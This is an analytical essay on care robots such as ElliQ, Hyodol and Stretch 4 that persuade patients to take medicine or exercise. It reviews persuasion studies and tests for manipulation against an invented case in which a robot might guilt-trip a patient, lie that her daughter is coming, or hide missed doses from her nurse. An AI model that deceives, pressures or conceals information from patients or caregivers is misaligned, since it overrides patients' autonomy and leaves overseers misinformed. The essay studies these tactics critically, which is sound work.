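# When Care Robots Persuade Patients: Manipulation, Deception and Concealment in the Pursuit of Health Goals

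## Care robots, their health goals and the people around them

A care robot is a physically present robot that supports a patient or an older person through social interaction, physical help or both. Many care robots now try to change what the person does, using reminders, suggestions, praise and coaxing to get them to take medicine, drink water or get out of bed. Philosophers, roboticists and lawyers disagree about when this persuasion becomes manipulation, and whether a benefit to the patient's health can excuse it. They also disagree about robots that mislead patients for the patients' own benefit, and about robots that withhold information from patients or caregivers (the relatives, nurses, therapists and care workers responsible for some part of the care).

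*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen et al., 2025) reviewed 248 publications and sorted care robots roughly into two overlapping categories. Physically assistive robots fetch, carry and lift, or support the patient's own movements. Socially assistive robots hold conversations, simulate emotions or put people in touch with one another. A robot that persuades someone to eat lunch belongs mainly in the social category, even if it can also give physical help.

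### Three robots in use

The Israeli company Intuition Robotics makes ElliQ, a tabletop robot that resembles a small lamp with a swivelling head and sits next to a touch screen. Unlike a smart speaker, which waits for a command, ElliQ starts conversations. It can light up when someone walks into the room, ask how the person slept, suggest some stretching or mention a medicine. For *Forget Gen Z*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, who has had an ElliQ for about four years. He felt like a dummy talking to it at first, but then found that "it's like you have somebody living with you". He sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while.

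ElliQ is now in thousands of American homes, according to the University of Texas Medical Branch (2026). In October, the university was recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with the robot for about eight weeks. Melissa Morrow, who leads the study, points out that a device can work as its makers intended and still be something a person doesn't want to use.

People who want ElliQ seem to use it a lot. In a pilot in Washington State, participants engaged with it 60 times a day on average, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*. They averaged 145 health-related activities and 130 wellness-related ones a year. Sixty engagements a day is about 22,000 a year, so the health activities seem to be a small share of the total, even if each one takes several exchanges. The machine that reminds people to take a tablet is one they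 use the rest of the day for the weather, games and small talk. In the same pilot, 95% of participants reported feeling less lonely, but these figures don't measure whether anyone took more of their tablets.

Hyodol, a robot used in South Korea, is a cuddly doll in the form of a young child. Bang Chun-ja, who is 78 and lives alone, received one from her municipality, according to *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026), an AFP story published by Geo News. The doll greets her when she comes home, reminds her not to skip meals or medication, and tells her it loves her. It also asks her to pat its head, hold its hand and share her snacks, although it cannot eat.

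It is unclear how many Hyodol dolls are in use. The maker counts around 14,500, including those that individuals own, governments rent out or nursing homes keep. A South Korean newspaper article by 구 (2026), *7살 손주 '효돌이'로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통*, gives a figure of about 500 across 185 local governments, or fewer than three each. The two figures may count different things, but the gap is very large.

The third robot is at an earlier stage. Brian Marquis, 59, has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash. Several times a day, a wheeled robot rolls into the living room of his New Hampshire apartment and asks whether he wants to exercise, "yes or no". If he agrees, its screen changes from a googly-eyed face to a workout video. It also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) identifies the robot as a Stretch 4, made by Hello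 Robot. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs it with funding from the US government's National Institute on Aging.

The robot follows a written routine that hangs on Brian's wall, according to *機器人陪長輩，家人少做什麼？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the same household. The routine, which the robot did not draw up, includes exercise instructions, meal and medication reminders and the evening's tasks. The robot does not decide whether he takes a medicine or how much. Hello Robot lists the Stretch 4 at $29,950 but does not yet sell it to individuals for use at home. Home use is still a small trial involving engineers and occupational therapists.

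### The people around the patient

In practice, a reminder from one of these robots involves several people besides the patient.

The family is the most visible of them. Brenda Marquis, Brian's wife, uses a motorised wheelchair and had struggled to find enough home care staff. She wrote to the university asking about robots. Before the robot came, she was afraid to leave Brian alone for long and had her groceries delivered; now, 林 reports, she can go out and shop. Momotaz Begum, the computer scientist who runs the laboratory, told the reporter that she is trying to reduce the burden on the caregiver. So when the robot gets Brian to do his exercises, it also helps Brenda. The prompt therefore has a purpose beyond the patient's health, though that is no objection to the robot.

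Clinicians and care workers supply many of the goals and receive much of the information. In 2022 the trade publication The Robot Report described nurses at Intuition Robotics who helped ElliQ users set goals, so that the robot would know how to help each of them. ElliQ now also sends clinicians what the company calls a "check-engine-light" alert to signal that a change in a user's condition calls for an assessment. Hyodol's users consent in advance to their welfare workers receiving certain recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain.

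The manufacturer decides what the robot tends to say. Hyodol can converse through ChatGPT, but it also has scripts that Kim Ji-hee, the head of the company, based on interviews with older people. One of the earliest greets someone coming home with "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day". Kim told AFP that the company deliberately made the doll's character dependent on its user, because many older Koreans spent their lives providing for others and feel empty once nobody needs them. The company thus chose which feelings the doll would stir in its users, based on a considered theory of what lonely people want.

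The people and organisations around a care robot also include whoever pays for it. An ElliQ subscription starts at $40 a month, plus a $250 initiation fee, but programmes such as the one run by New York's Office for the Aging provide the device free to older people. In March 2026, Intuition Robotics (2026) announced that Washington State would offer it through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, to eligible people who receive care services at home. Younger adults with physical, intellectual or developmental disabilities can also qualify. The ElliQ brochure for these clients advertises medication reminders, blood pressure tracking and help with "following your care plan".

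Dor Skuler, the company's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that selling to insurers meant changing its pitch from ElliQ's benefits for older adults to its benefits for health plans, which are "measured in ROI", or return on investment. The robot now helps plans to complete health questionnaires and improve their results on two standard sets of quality measures. Skuler argues that the interests are aligned, since an extra year of independence at home improves the person's life and saves the state money.

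The interests of patients, relatives and health plans often align, as when a patient takes a tablet. They diverge when the patient refuses, because the refusal can worry a daughter and lower a health plan's quality score while sparing the patient an evening of side effects. Leineweber and colleagues group the ethical issues in their review by whom they affect: care recipients, care providers (including relatives), and society and the health system. Manufacturers have no group of their own, which is a little odd given how much of the robots' influence they design.

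### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is influence on belief or action that leaves the person free to weigh it and refuse. Robotics researchers use the word more loosely, for almost any attempt by a robot to change behaviour. The looser use is convenient as long as it doesn't imply that an attempt is acceptable, since a particular attempt may turn out to be manipulative or deceptive.

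A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that makes people more likely to choose one option, without forbidding the others or making them hard to choose. A robot nudges its owner if it mentions the tablet just as they are pouring a glass of water. Coercion means getting someone to act by force, or by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. A robot would be coercing its owner if it locked the front door until they took the tablet.

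Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that philosophers typically distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion, and discusses whether every form of influence between the two counts as manipulation. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, describes it as a means of getting people to do what they were not initially inclined to do, and so as a form of power. That description also fits honest persuasion, and Noggle calls telling the two apart important and difficult. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, finds that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of manipulation. As a starting point, manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually think is wrong, though its exact definition is disputed.

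Deception is causing or sustaining a false belief. Whether it has to be intentional is also disputed, and robots complicate the dispute. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani define deception as a deliberate act to change someone's beliefs towards something known to be untrue. (Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to a machine.) In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher sees a problem with definitions that depend on the deceiver's state of mind, because a robot may mislead people about whether it has intentions at all.

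By Danaher's own definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal, such as speech or a humanlike glance, in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal. Usually the signal is false or misleading. The violation must also serve an ulterior end, either the robot's own or that of a third party such as its manufacturer. This definition can be applied without settling whether the robot intended to deceive.

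He then divides robot deception by what the signal is about.

- *External state deception* is a false or misleading signal about the world outside the robot. Danaher's example is a diagnostic robot that gives patients a misleading picture of their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment.
- *Superficial state deception* is a signal that the robot has a feeling or capacity that it lacks. A robot that seems to look at someone but cannot see would be a case, though Danaher doubts that most examples of this kind are really deception.
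- *Hidden state deception* is the concealment of a capacity or state that the robot does have. Danaher takes the standard example from earlier writers: a robot turns its eyes away while a concealed camera goes on recording.

### The evening tablet

An invented case gives these terms something to work on. A woman of 82 lives at home with a talking robot. Her doctor has prescribed a blood pressure tablet for the evenings, and she often skips it. She does not have dementia, and she hasn't told anyone why she skips it. She has a daughter, and a nurse who keeps an eye on her treatment. One evening the tablet is still in its box, and the robot can do one of five things:

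- (a) state the tablet's benefit, which is that it lowers her risk of a stroke;
- (b) say that most people her age take theirs;
- (c) say "I'll be very upset if you don't";
- (d) say that her daughter is coming to check, which is false;
- (e) promise not to tell the nurse about missed doses.

Babel and colleagues wrote the line about being upset for a harder situation. Their patient is taking medication in adverse circumstances, such as chemotherapy, and might respond only to a robot that seems to have feelings. They offer the line as an extreme example that might be permissible with careful wording, with the patient's consent beforehand, or as a stopgap until a human can help. The woman with the blood pressure tablet is in a more ordinary situation, and the robot will face the same choice again tomorrow evening.

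All five options aim to lower the patient's blood pressure, which is a good aim because high blood pressure causes strokes. If a good aim were enough to justify the means, we could choose among the options by testing each one and keeping whichever left the fewest tablets in the box.

One reason to hesitate is that taking the tablets is not the only outcome that matters. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026), a review of the research, warns about strategies such as stressing health risks, giving negative feedback and comparing people with others. These can win compliance in some settings, but repeated use may leave people feeling guilty, patronised or demoralised. A robot that encourages a patient to take an evening tablet could end up using them every day.

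The robot's health goal for the 82-year-old woman may also not be her own, or not only her own. Danaher proposes asking of any robot deception, "whose motives do the robot's signals really serve?" He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano woos Roxane through letters that another man passes off as his own. What the robot tells the woman may reflect her doctor's judgement, her daughter's worry, a company's script and an insurer's target, all in one friendly voice. She may share all these aims, but nobody has asked her yet.

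Suppose the robot chooses to tell her that it will be upset if she skips her tablet. She takes the tablet every night for a year because she doesn't want to hurt the robot's feelings, and her blood pressure comes down. Has anything gone wrong?

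## How care robots persuade, and how well it works

In *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change*, Jiaxin Xu and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of robots that promote healthy behaviour. Of the 38 laboratory or field studies, 25 consisted of a single interaction, and the longest lasted between three and six months. Only two of the 39 dealt with medication. Researchers therefore know much more about what robots can say to people than about whether people keep doing what the robots ask, such as taking tablets for a year.

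### Twenty-four techniques

Xu and colleagues sorted the robots' behaviour into 24 techniques in four groups. The number after each technique shows how many studies used it.

| Group | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Coaching (help with the action itself) | feedback on performance (23), instructions (19), suggestions (15), demonstrating the action (13), explaining health consequences (12), goal setting (5), turning exercise into a game (3), rewards such as a song or a fist bump (2), self-monitoring (2) |
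| Counselling (prompts to reflect) | recalling past success (3), talking through pros and cons (2), imagining future outcomes (2), problem solving (2) |
| Social influence | authority (6), conformity (3), reciprocity (3), social rituals (2), learning from others (2), support from others (2), comparison (1), cooperation (1) |
| Persuasion-enhancing | bodily presence (13), personalisation (9), social bonding (9) |

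Most of this persuasion is ordinary coaching. A typical robot explains an exercise, demonstrates it and tells the person "You are doing great". Praise alone appeared in 20 studies. Stating the benefit, which is option (a) in the case of the evening tablet, is also ordinary coaching. For example, one robot told people that "Drinking water is crucial for blood and bones".

Counselling is much rarer, appearing in only three studies. The robots in these studies asked people to recall a time when they had been doing better, or to say what worried them about carrying on as they were. A counselling robot might ask the woman why she skips her tablet, a question that none of her robot's five options includes.

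The social influence group has the most varied lines. To claim authority, one robot told people "I have been programmed by physiotherapists who specialize in exercise", and another cited research, saying "Studies indicate that dehydration can cause fatigue". To invoke conformity, some robots said "Most people have taken something to drink", and one told people that its suggestion reflected what everybody else on their floor liked. Option (b), telling the woman that most people her age take their tablets, also invokes conformity. To use reciprocity, which takes more setting up, a robot in a shared workspace first asked people to do a small voluntary job, such as returning books, and then gave them exercise instructions as a favour in return.

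Xu and colleagues' category of support from others includes a robot that contacted caregivers over Skype when someone missed a dose. Option (e), the promise not to tell the nurse, is the opposite approach.

Designers add persuasion-enhancing techniques to strengthen the other techniques, but they don't persuade anyone by themselves. Robots showed empathy by asking people how they were feeling, acting happy when people made progress, showing concern when they were tired and reassuring them when they failed. A robot claimed similarity by saying, "It seems like we have similar ideas about exercising".

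Studies used about four techniques at once on average, so it is often hard to tell which of them was responsible for the results. Xu and colleagues did not try to rank the techniques by effectiveness, because the studies differ too much in the behaviours they target and how they measure them. Evidence about which techniques work better has to come from individual experiments.

### What a physical body adds

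Unlike an app, a robot can roll up to someone, look them in the eye and point at a glass of water while suggesting a drink. Researchers have tried all of these. Xu and colleagues say that physical presence is a strong social cue, which leads people to take advice more seriously. Humanlike or animal-like movement adds to the effect. They also report that people comply more often with a robot in the room than with an agent that has no body.

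*Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* (Konijn, Peeper and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people followed a robot's instructions more closely than those of a tablet running the same software with the same voice, so the words and the voice can't fully explain a robot's influence. Touch may also help. In an older experiment by Nakagawa and colleagues, people worked longer at a monotonous task if a robot had first actively stroked their hand.

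Konijn and colleagues ran their own comparison with students who felt lonely during the Covid-19 pandemic. The students did three short sessions of online cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which trains people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. One group used a text website, another used the same website with an on-screen character, and the third did the sessions with a small humanoid robot called Nao. The researchers kept the robot still to match the other two versions.

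Four of the 43 students dropped out, all from the group using the plain website. Nobody in the robot group did, even though they had to travel to a particular place for every session. This suggests the robot may have helped keep students in the study, but four is a tiny number, and having somewhere to go may keep people coming with or without a robot.

### Goodwill, shared opinions and a wrist exercise

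In *Effective Persuasion Strategies for Socially Assistive Robots* (2019), Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues measured persuasion by counting how many times people repeated a wrist exercise at a robot's request. Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, asked 92 people in Bristol to turn their wrist over and over, which is an exercise for tennis elbow. The participants had no wrist problems and could stop whenever they liked. A hidden operator controlled the robot according to a fixed protocol.

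Before the exercise, the robot held a short conversation that included three questions. Only this conversation differed between the groups:

- In the neutral version, the robot gave facts about itself, Bristol's traffic and the summer weather. People then did 15.1 repetitions on average.
- In the expertise version, it mentioned the physiotherapists behind its programming and gave facts about tennis elbow. The average was 19.5.
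- In the goodwill version, it said "I'm pleased to meet you and looking forward to working together", asked how the person felt and responded in kind. The average was 24.9.
- In the similarity version, it asked about exercise preferences, such as indoors or outdoors, and claimed each time to have chosen the same answer. The average was 25.3.

Goodwill and claimed similarity each raised the number of repetitions by about two thirds compared with the neutral version, and both differences were statistically significant. The expertise version did not differ significantly from the neutral one. The robot ended the session at 30 repetitions, when some people would probably have continued, so the true gap could be larger.

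These are large effects for a minute or so of small talk. Winkle and colleagues draw on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a psychological theory in which people can be persuaded by weighing the arguments (the central route) or by cues such as whether the speaker is likeable or resembles them (the peripheral route). They rely more on these cues when they have little motivation to think the matter through. People have little reason to think hard about turning a healthy wrist, and the researchers suspect that many patients approach their prescribed exercises in a similar frame of mind.

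When someone said they preferred exercising outdoors, the robot claimed to prefer it too. That claim gives the person no reason to turn their wrist, but it worked about as well as anything else in the experiment. Whether this makes it manipulative depends on the test one applies.

The groups did not differ significantly in how credible or likeable they found the robot, and participants who liked it more did not do more repetitions. About half of those who heard the goodwill or similarity conversation thought the robot's behaviour was not very genuine or not genuine at all, but this made no measurable difference to how much they exercised. One participant thought the behaviour was genuine, but was "very aware that somebody else programmed it to be genuine".

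Winkle and colleagues offer several explanations. The questionnaire was written for judging people and may not suit robots, or the encouragement that every group heard during the exercise may have shaped the answers. The conversation may also have changed what people did without changing what they consciously thought of the robot. If so, asking patients whether a robot is influencing them would be a poor way to find out.

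The experiment is weak evidence about elderly patients. Nearly half of the participants were aged 25 to 34, and only one was over 65. Each met the robot once. *Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception* (2021), a later paper by the same group, redesigned the conversation to be more open about the robot being a machine, but it tested the new version on people watching videos, so it did not count repetitions again.

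The weak result for expertise may reflect whose expertise the robot invokes. *Appeals to Expertise Make Robots Persuasive in Human-Robot Healthcare Interaction* (2025) tested whether a robot could persuade professional elderly care workers to drink water. The robot referred to research with some participants and appealed to the participants' own expertise with others. Both approaches had some influence on how much they drank, but only the appeal to their own expertise had a significant effect. Robots seem to persuade people more easily by crediting them with knowledge than by claiming knowledge themselves.

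### Feelings against reasons

A laboratory study tested a friendlier version of option (c), "I'll be very upset if you don't". In *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess*, Saunderson and Nejat (2019) had 200 people estimate the number of jelly beans in a jar. Two robots competed to influence each estimate, using strategies from a set of ten.

The University of Toronto's engineering faculty published some of the robots' lines. The emotional robot clutched its hands towards its chest and said, "It would make me happy if you used my guess". The logical robot pointed repeatedly at the jar, as if counting, and said its computer vision system could detect a certain number of beans. A critical robot told people they would be idiots not to take its guess. Saunderson expected the logical appeal to work best, but the emotional one did slightly better, and some participants responded with "oohs"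 and "awws".

This study was exploratory and compared ten strategies, so a narrow lead could easily have been due to chance. In a follow-up, *Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction*, Saunderson and Nejat (2022) used the jelly bean task again, but with one robot making either an emotional or a logical appeal and the other behaving neutrally. The emotional appeal had significantly more influence than both the logical appeal and the neutral behaviour. Age and gender made no significant difference, but people in business, engineering and the physical sciences moved closer to the robot's suggestion than people in the life sciences and humanities did.

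That is a repeat by the same laboratory with the same task, and the task makes persuasion easy. People have no considered view about the number of jelly beans in a jar, and they lose nothing by going along with a robot. A woman who skips her tablet probably has a reason, even if she keeps it to herself, so she may be harder to persuade. *Never say never* (Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues, 2026) also cites contrary research on language models, in which prompts that encouraged reasoning and evidence produced more persuasive output than prompts that relied on emotion or rhetoric alone. Perhaps emotional appeals work only when the persuader has a body that can gesture.

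Saunderson's interest in persuasion comes from medicine. He told U of T Engineering that if a robot tells a patient to take their pills and the patient says no, "that's the end of the conversation", and somebody has to call a nurse. At that point, he argues, there is no reason to have the robot. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it treats the patient's refusal as a fault for the robot to fix.

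### Pressure and resistance

More forceful robots do not reliably get more compliance. Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, had a Pepper robot suggest answers to people doing difficult attention and memory tasks. According to U of T Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, the robot was introduced to some of the 32 participants as the experimenter in charge of the session. For others, Saunderson was the experimenter and the robot was there to help. The robot persuaded people more as a helper. It also had more influence when it offered money for correct answers than when it took money away for wrong ones.

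Saunderson and Nejat suggest that this aversion may arise because people do not accept a robot as a legitimate authority, find its behaviour domineering, or feel that it threatens their autonomy. The aversion seemed particularly strong among men, though 32 people is a small sample for comparing men with women. According to U of T Engineering, the rounds with rewards came before those with penalties. If the order was the same for everyone, practice or growing tired of the robot could explain some of the difference between the two.

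Psychologists call the anger and inward arguing back that people experience when they feel someone is threatening their freedom *reactance*. *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction* measured it in people whom a robot was trying to persuade. Participants felt less anger at a robot with a trustworthy-looking face, and had fewer negative thoughts when its apparent gender matched their own. The effects look small, since average reactance ranged only from 1.38 to 1.63 across the gender combinations, and individual scores varied much more.

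These findings are about how to reduce people's resistance, which can be done without making the robot less pushy. A designer could use a trustworthy face to make an honest reminder less irritating, or to make a patient more likely to accept a pushy one.

Rudeness sometimes works, too. In one study in the review, a robot taunted people doing squats with lines such as "Can you even make it?". Xu and colleagues cite the study as a sign that negative feedback can motivate people, and note that almost every other robot they reviewed was always positive. They suggest more research on negative strategies, despite their own warning about guilt.

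Xu and colleagues have little evidence for the guilt they warn about. They cite research on competition and comparison in health interventions generally, and they ask robotics researchers to start measuring harms such as reactance alongside compliance. An experiment that measures only repetitions will count participants as successes even if they felt guilty.

In option (c), the robot tells the woman it would be upset, which combines an appeal to its feelings with something like a penalty. Appeals to feelings did well in the jelly bean experiment, but penalties did worse than rewards in the memory tasks. These experiments give little basis for predicting whether she would be touched or annoyed, and none for predicting how she would respond on the hundredth evening.

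### From one session to every evening

The two medication studies in the review give little direct evidence on whether a robot can persuade someone to take an evening tablet, because neither counted tablets, going by the measures that Xu and colleagues list. In one, a six-week trial, older people rated their own adherence on a questionnaire. In the other, older adults visited a laboratory once and answered questions about their motivation.

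The evidence is similar for sitting too much, which two studies tried to reduce. In one, the workspace robot that asked people to return books met each person once. In the other, students came to a laboratory for two weekly sessions with a small robot called Misty, and researchers measured their behaviour from video. Even with only two sessions, this study was longer than most of the laboratory work.

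Only two of the 39 studies focused on clinical patients, and nine focused on older adults. One of the two patient studies, in which a robot served as a training assistant in cardiac rehabilitation, was also the longest in the review. In about half of the studies, the participants were students and adults from the general population, who are easier to recruit and are mostly not ill, frail or dependent on whoever supplied the robot.

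Meeting a robot is still a novelty for most people, and some may do what it asks because they are curious or amused. Winkle and colleagues gave people time to get used to Pepper before the session, but still found that they liked it more afterwards, whichever conversation they had heard. The researchers attributed this partly to novelty. Novelty can't explain why the goodwill group did more repetitions than the neutral group, since the robot was equally new to both. But it might explain why small talk with a robot mattered so much, and the effect could fade after the robot has greeted someone warmly every morning for weeks.

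Some evidence points the other way. Kian, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises*, mention a long-running study in which people rated their interactions with a robot more highly even as the novelty wore off. Anthony Niemiec has kept his ElliQ for about four years. But people can keep enjoying a robot's company long after they stop doing the stretches it suggests.

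### Robots that choose their own words

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote the robot's lines in advance. A robot that runs on a large language model generates its own lines, so its makers don't know exactly what it will say to a patient who refuses.

Vonschallen and colleagues studied what such a model does when left to choose. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, to play a robot that accompanies people to physiotherapy, and gave it an imaginary elderly patient who did not want to go. The patient's lines were the same every time: the patient was not in the mood, then still not up for it, then had a painful knee, and finally might have the flu. The researchers varied what they told the model, for instance that it should be assertive, or that the patient was 85 and had worked as an administrative assistant.

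Twenty-seven observers then rated some of the dialogues. They found the robot more persuasive when it had instructions to be assertive and expressive, and also when it had information about the patient's age and former job. Adding a long passage on the benefits of physiotherapy made no significant difference to the ratings, possibly because the model already had that information.

The experiment measured only perceived persuasiveness. The imaginary patient refuses whatever the robot says, so the experiment could not show anyone changing their mind, and in the wrist exercise people's opinions of the robot did not predict what they did. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than the models available in late 2026, which may well be more persuasive and may handle a refusal differently.

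Kian and colleagues had 38 university students do CBT exercises at home for 15 days with a small crocheted robot, a text chatbot or ordinary worksheets. The robot and the chatbot used the same model, again GPT-3.5, and students in every group typed their answers, so the main difference between the two was the robot's body and voice. Psychological distress fell significantly in the robot group but not in the chatbot group.

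That is weak evidence that the robot's body helped, because distress also fell significantly in the worksheet group. With about a dozen students in each group, a significant fall in one and not in another doesn't show that the two really differed. The robot did better on immediate relief. Anxiety fell significantly over a session on more days in the robot group than in the other two groups combined.

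For exercise, the results with language models are much like the older ones. In *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, Silacci, Boldi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 studies of conversational agents and found positive effects on engagement, but limited evidence of lasting change in measured physical activity.

The physiotherapy dialogues are also relevant to the woman and her tablet. In the version with the most basic instructions, the robot is gentle throughout, but it does not offer to postpone the session just because the patient doesn't want to go. When the patient is not in the mood, it says that it understands, mentions recovery and asks what is wrong. When the patient refuses again, it offers to look for ways to boost their motivation. When the patient mentions a sore knee, it suggests asking the physiotherapist to adjust the session. It proposes another day only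 when the patient reports the flu.

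## Tests for when persuasion becomes manipulation

An experiment can show that a robot's friendly remark gets people to turn their wrists more often, but whether the remark was manipulative depends on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of how to identify manipulation from the question of when and why it is wrong. We could decide that a robot manipulated its owner and was right to do so, though people tend to treat the two questions as one because calling someone manipulative is usually a complaint.

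The simplest test, which counts all influence other than rational argument and coercion as manipulation, is too broad. It would include graphic warnings about smoking, even accurate ones, as well as dressing up for a job interview and giving a care robot a pleasant voice. Philosophers have proposed narrower tests, four of which are relevant to what the robot says to the woman with the evening tablet.

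### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they make decisions. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Arguments and threats don't count as manipulation because they are made openly.

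This account is most convincing for influences that work better when nobody notices them. According to Susser and colleagues, a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative because it relies on a bias that operates outside people's awareness. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it helps people think. The account also explains why personal data makes manipulation easier, since a company that knows someone's fears and habits can choose when to influence them. A robot in the home could learn when its owner is tired, lonely or inclined to agree.

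Option (a), telling the woman that the tablet lowers her risk of a stroke, passes because it is open and gives her something to think about. Option (d), the false claim that her daughter is coming to check, fails. Susser and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and they give an almost identical example in which someone lies to their partner that the partner's mother is about to visit, to get the house cleaned.

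Option (b), telling the woman that most people her age take their tablets, is harder to judge. A manipulator can exploit the "bandwagon effect", the tendency to go along with what others have decided. If the line works on her this way without her noticing, it is manipulative even if it is true.

Option (c), "I'll be very upset if you don't", seems to pass. The woman can tell that the robot wants her to take the tablet and that it is trying to make her feel bad about refusing. (If she wrongly believes that the robot can be upset, there is a hidden falsehood after all.)

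Many philosophers think an account of manipulation must be wrong if it doesn't count guilt trips as manipulation. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, who thinks the city is too dangerous, spends a weekend saying things like "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" She feels so guilty that she cancels. Her father has manipulated her, even though he didn't hide anything he did.

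Susser and colleagues reply that they suspect the guilt-tripper in cases like this is usually trying to be covert and failing. That may be true of some people, but it is hard to believe of Janice's father, who makes no effort to hide anything and gets what he wants.

Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on the victim. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to pride, then on this account no manipulation took place, even though the salesman acted just as he would have with a buyer who was fooled. The account would also suggest that people who could have noticed the trick are partly to blame for falling for it, and that the remedy is to educate the public. This would be convenient for the maker of a care robot, because a leaflet explaining the robot's techniques might be enough to stop them from counting as manipulative.

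The Bristol wrist experiment gives some reason to doubt that a leaflet would be enough. People who found the robot insincere did about as many repetitions as the rest, so their doubt didn't seem to protect them, though doubting a robot's sincerity isn't the same as recognising its technique.

### Trickery

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares manipulating people to adjusting their "psychological levers" of belief, desire and emotion, each of which has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person away from these ideals.

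This test groups acts that otherwise look unrelated, such as lying, which distorts a person's beliefs, and temptation, which distorts their desires. A true statement can also be manipulative if the speaker uses it to draw attention away from what is relevant.

Noggle's example of sulking applies to option (c). Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. Gretel already knows this, so he is sulking to make his preference weigh more in her decision than it should, not to inform her. A robot that says it will be upset does the same with a decision about the woman's own body, and she has much less reason to consider its feelings than Gretel has to consider Hansel's taste in food.

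Noggle's account doesn't condemn every appeal to feelings, which is a point in its favour. Noggle calls it moral persuasion when someone describes starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves. A psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgement is doing therapy. A fist bump from a robot isn't a reason to exercise, but if the patient already thinks they ought to exercise and can't get started, it pushes them towards what they think is best. Noggle would call that "non-rational counselling".

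Noggle's test for manipulation uses the influencer's ideals. Noggle compares this to lying, since people lie when they assert what they believe to be false, even if it is true. One advantage of this test is that people can always tell whether they are being manipulative by examining their own intentions.

So option (b) depends on what the person who chose the line was thinking. One designer might include it because a drug that most people the patient's age take is probably tolerable, which is relevant to her decision. Another might include it despite thinking that other people's habits are irrelevant to her decision, and only that designer is manipulating her.

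This reliance on sincerity is also the account's weak point. In Barnhill's example, Janice's father tries to make her feel extremely guilty and thinks that this guilt is appropriate, so by Noggle's test he is not manipulating her. Noggle accepts such results. On his account, a sincere advertiser does not manipulate, and neither does a child who sulks because they really believe everyone should be paying attention, though either may be doing something wrong in another way.

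Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, objects that this account ignores whether the influencer's beliefs about the other person's good are valid. This is a practical problem for care robots, because a designer who sincerely believed that patients ought to feel guilty about missed doses could program a robot to guilt-trip them without, on this account, manipulating anyone.

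Other philosophers in this tradition use an objective standard, which depends on whether the guilt really is out of place. By this standard, the father counts as a manipulator. The drawback is that people can manipulate without knowing it, which Noggle wanted to avoid. This drawback seems less serious when the influencer is a machine.

### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave one of the earliest philosophical accounts of manipulation in a 1986 book on informed consent. Their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, closely resembles option (c). A physician makes clear that they will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the physician. The patient could refuse, though it would be awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King call this manipulation and place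 it between rational persuasion and coercion.

Accounts of this kind best explain nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. The person being pressured usually notices these tactics, which need not involve any falsehood. They work by making refusal unpleasant, but not so unpleasant that the pressure becomes coercion. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver define coercion as an incentive so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist it.

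It is unclear how much pressure a robot can apply. A physician has authority, and the patient needs the relationship. The memory experiments with Pepper suggested that robots do poorly when they claim authority, and some patients would laugh at a robot that acted upset. But a patient who speaks to the robot sixty times a day, and to other people much less, might find its show of displeasure harder to bear than a doctor's.

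Option (a) applies no pressure if the robot says it once, because the robot isn't imposing the risk of stroke that comes with skipping tablets. If the robot mentions strokes every ten minutes until she gives in, it is nagging her and turning a good reason into pressure. Option (b) applies hardly any pressure, since the other people her age aren't there to disapprove of her.

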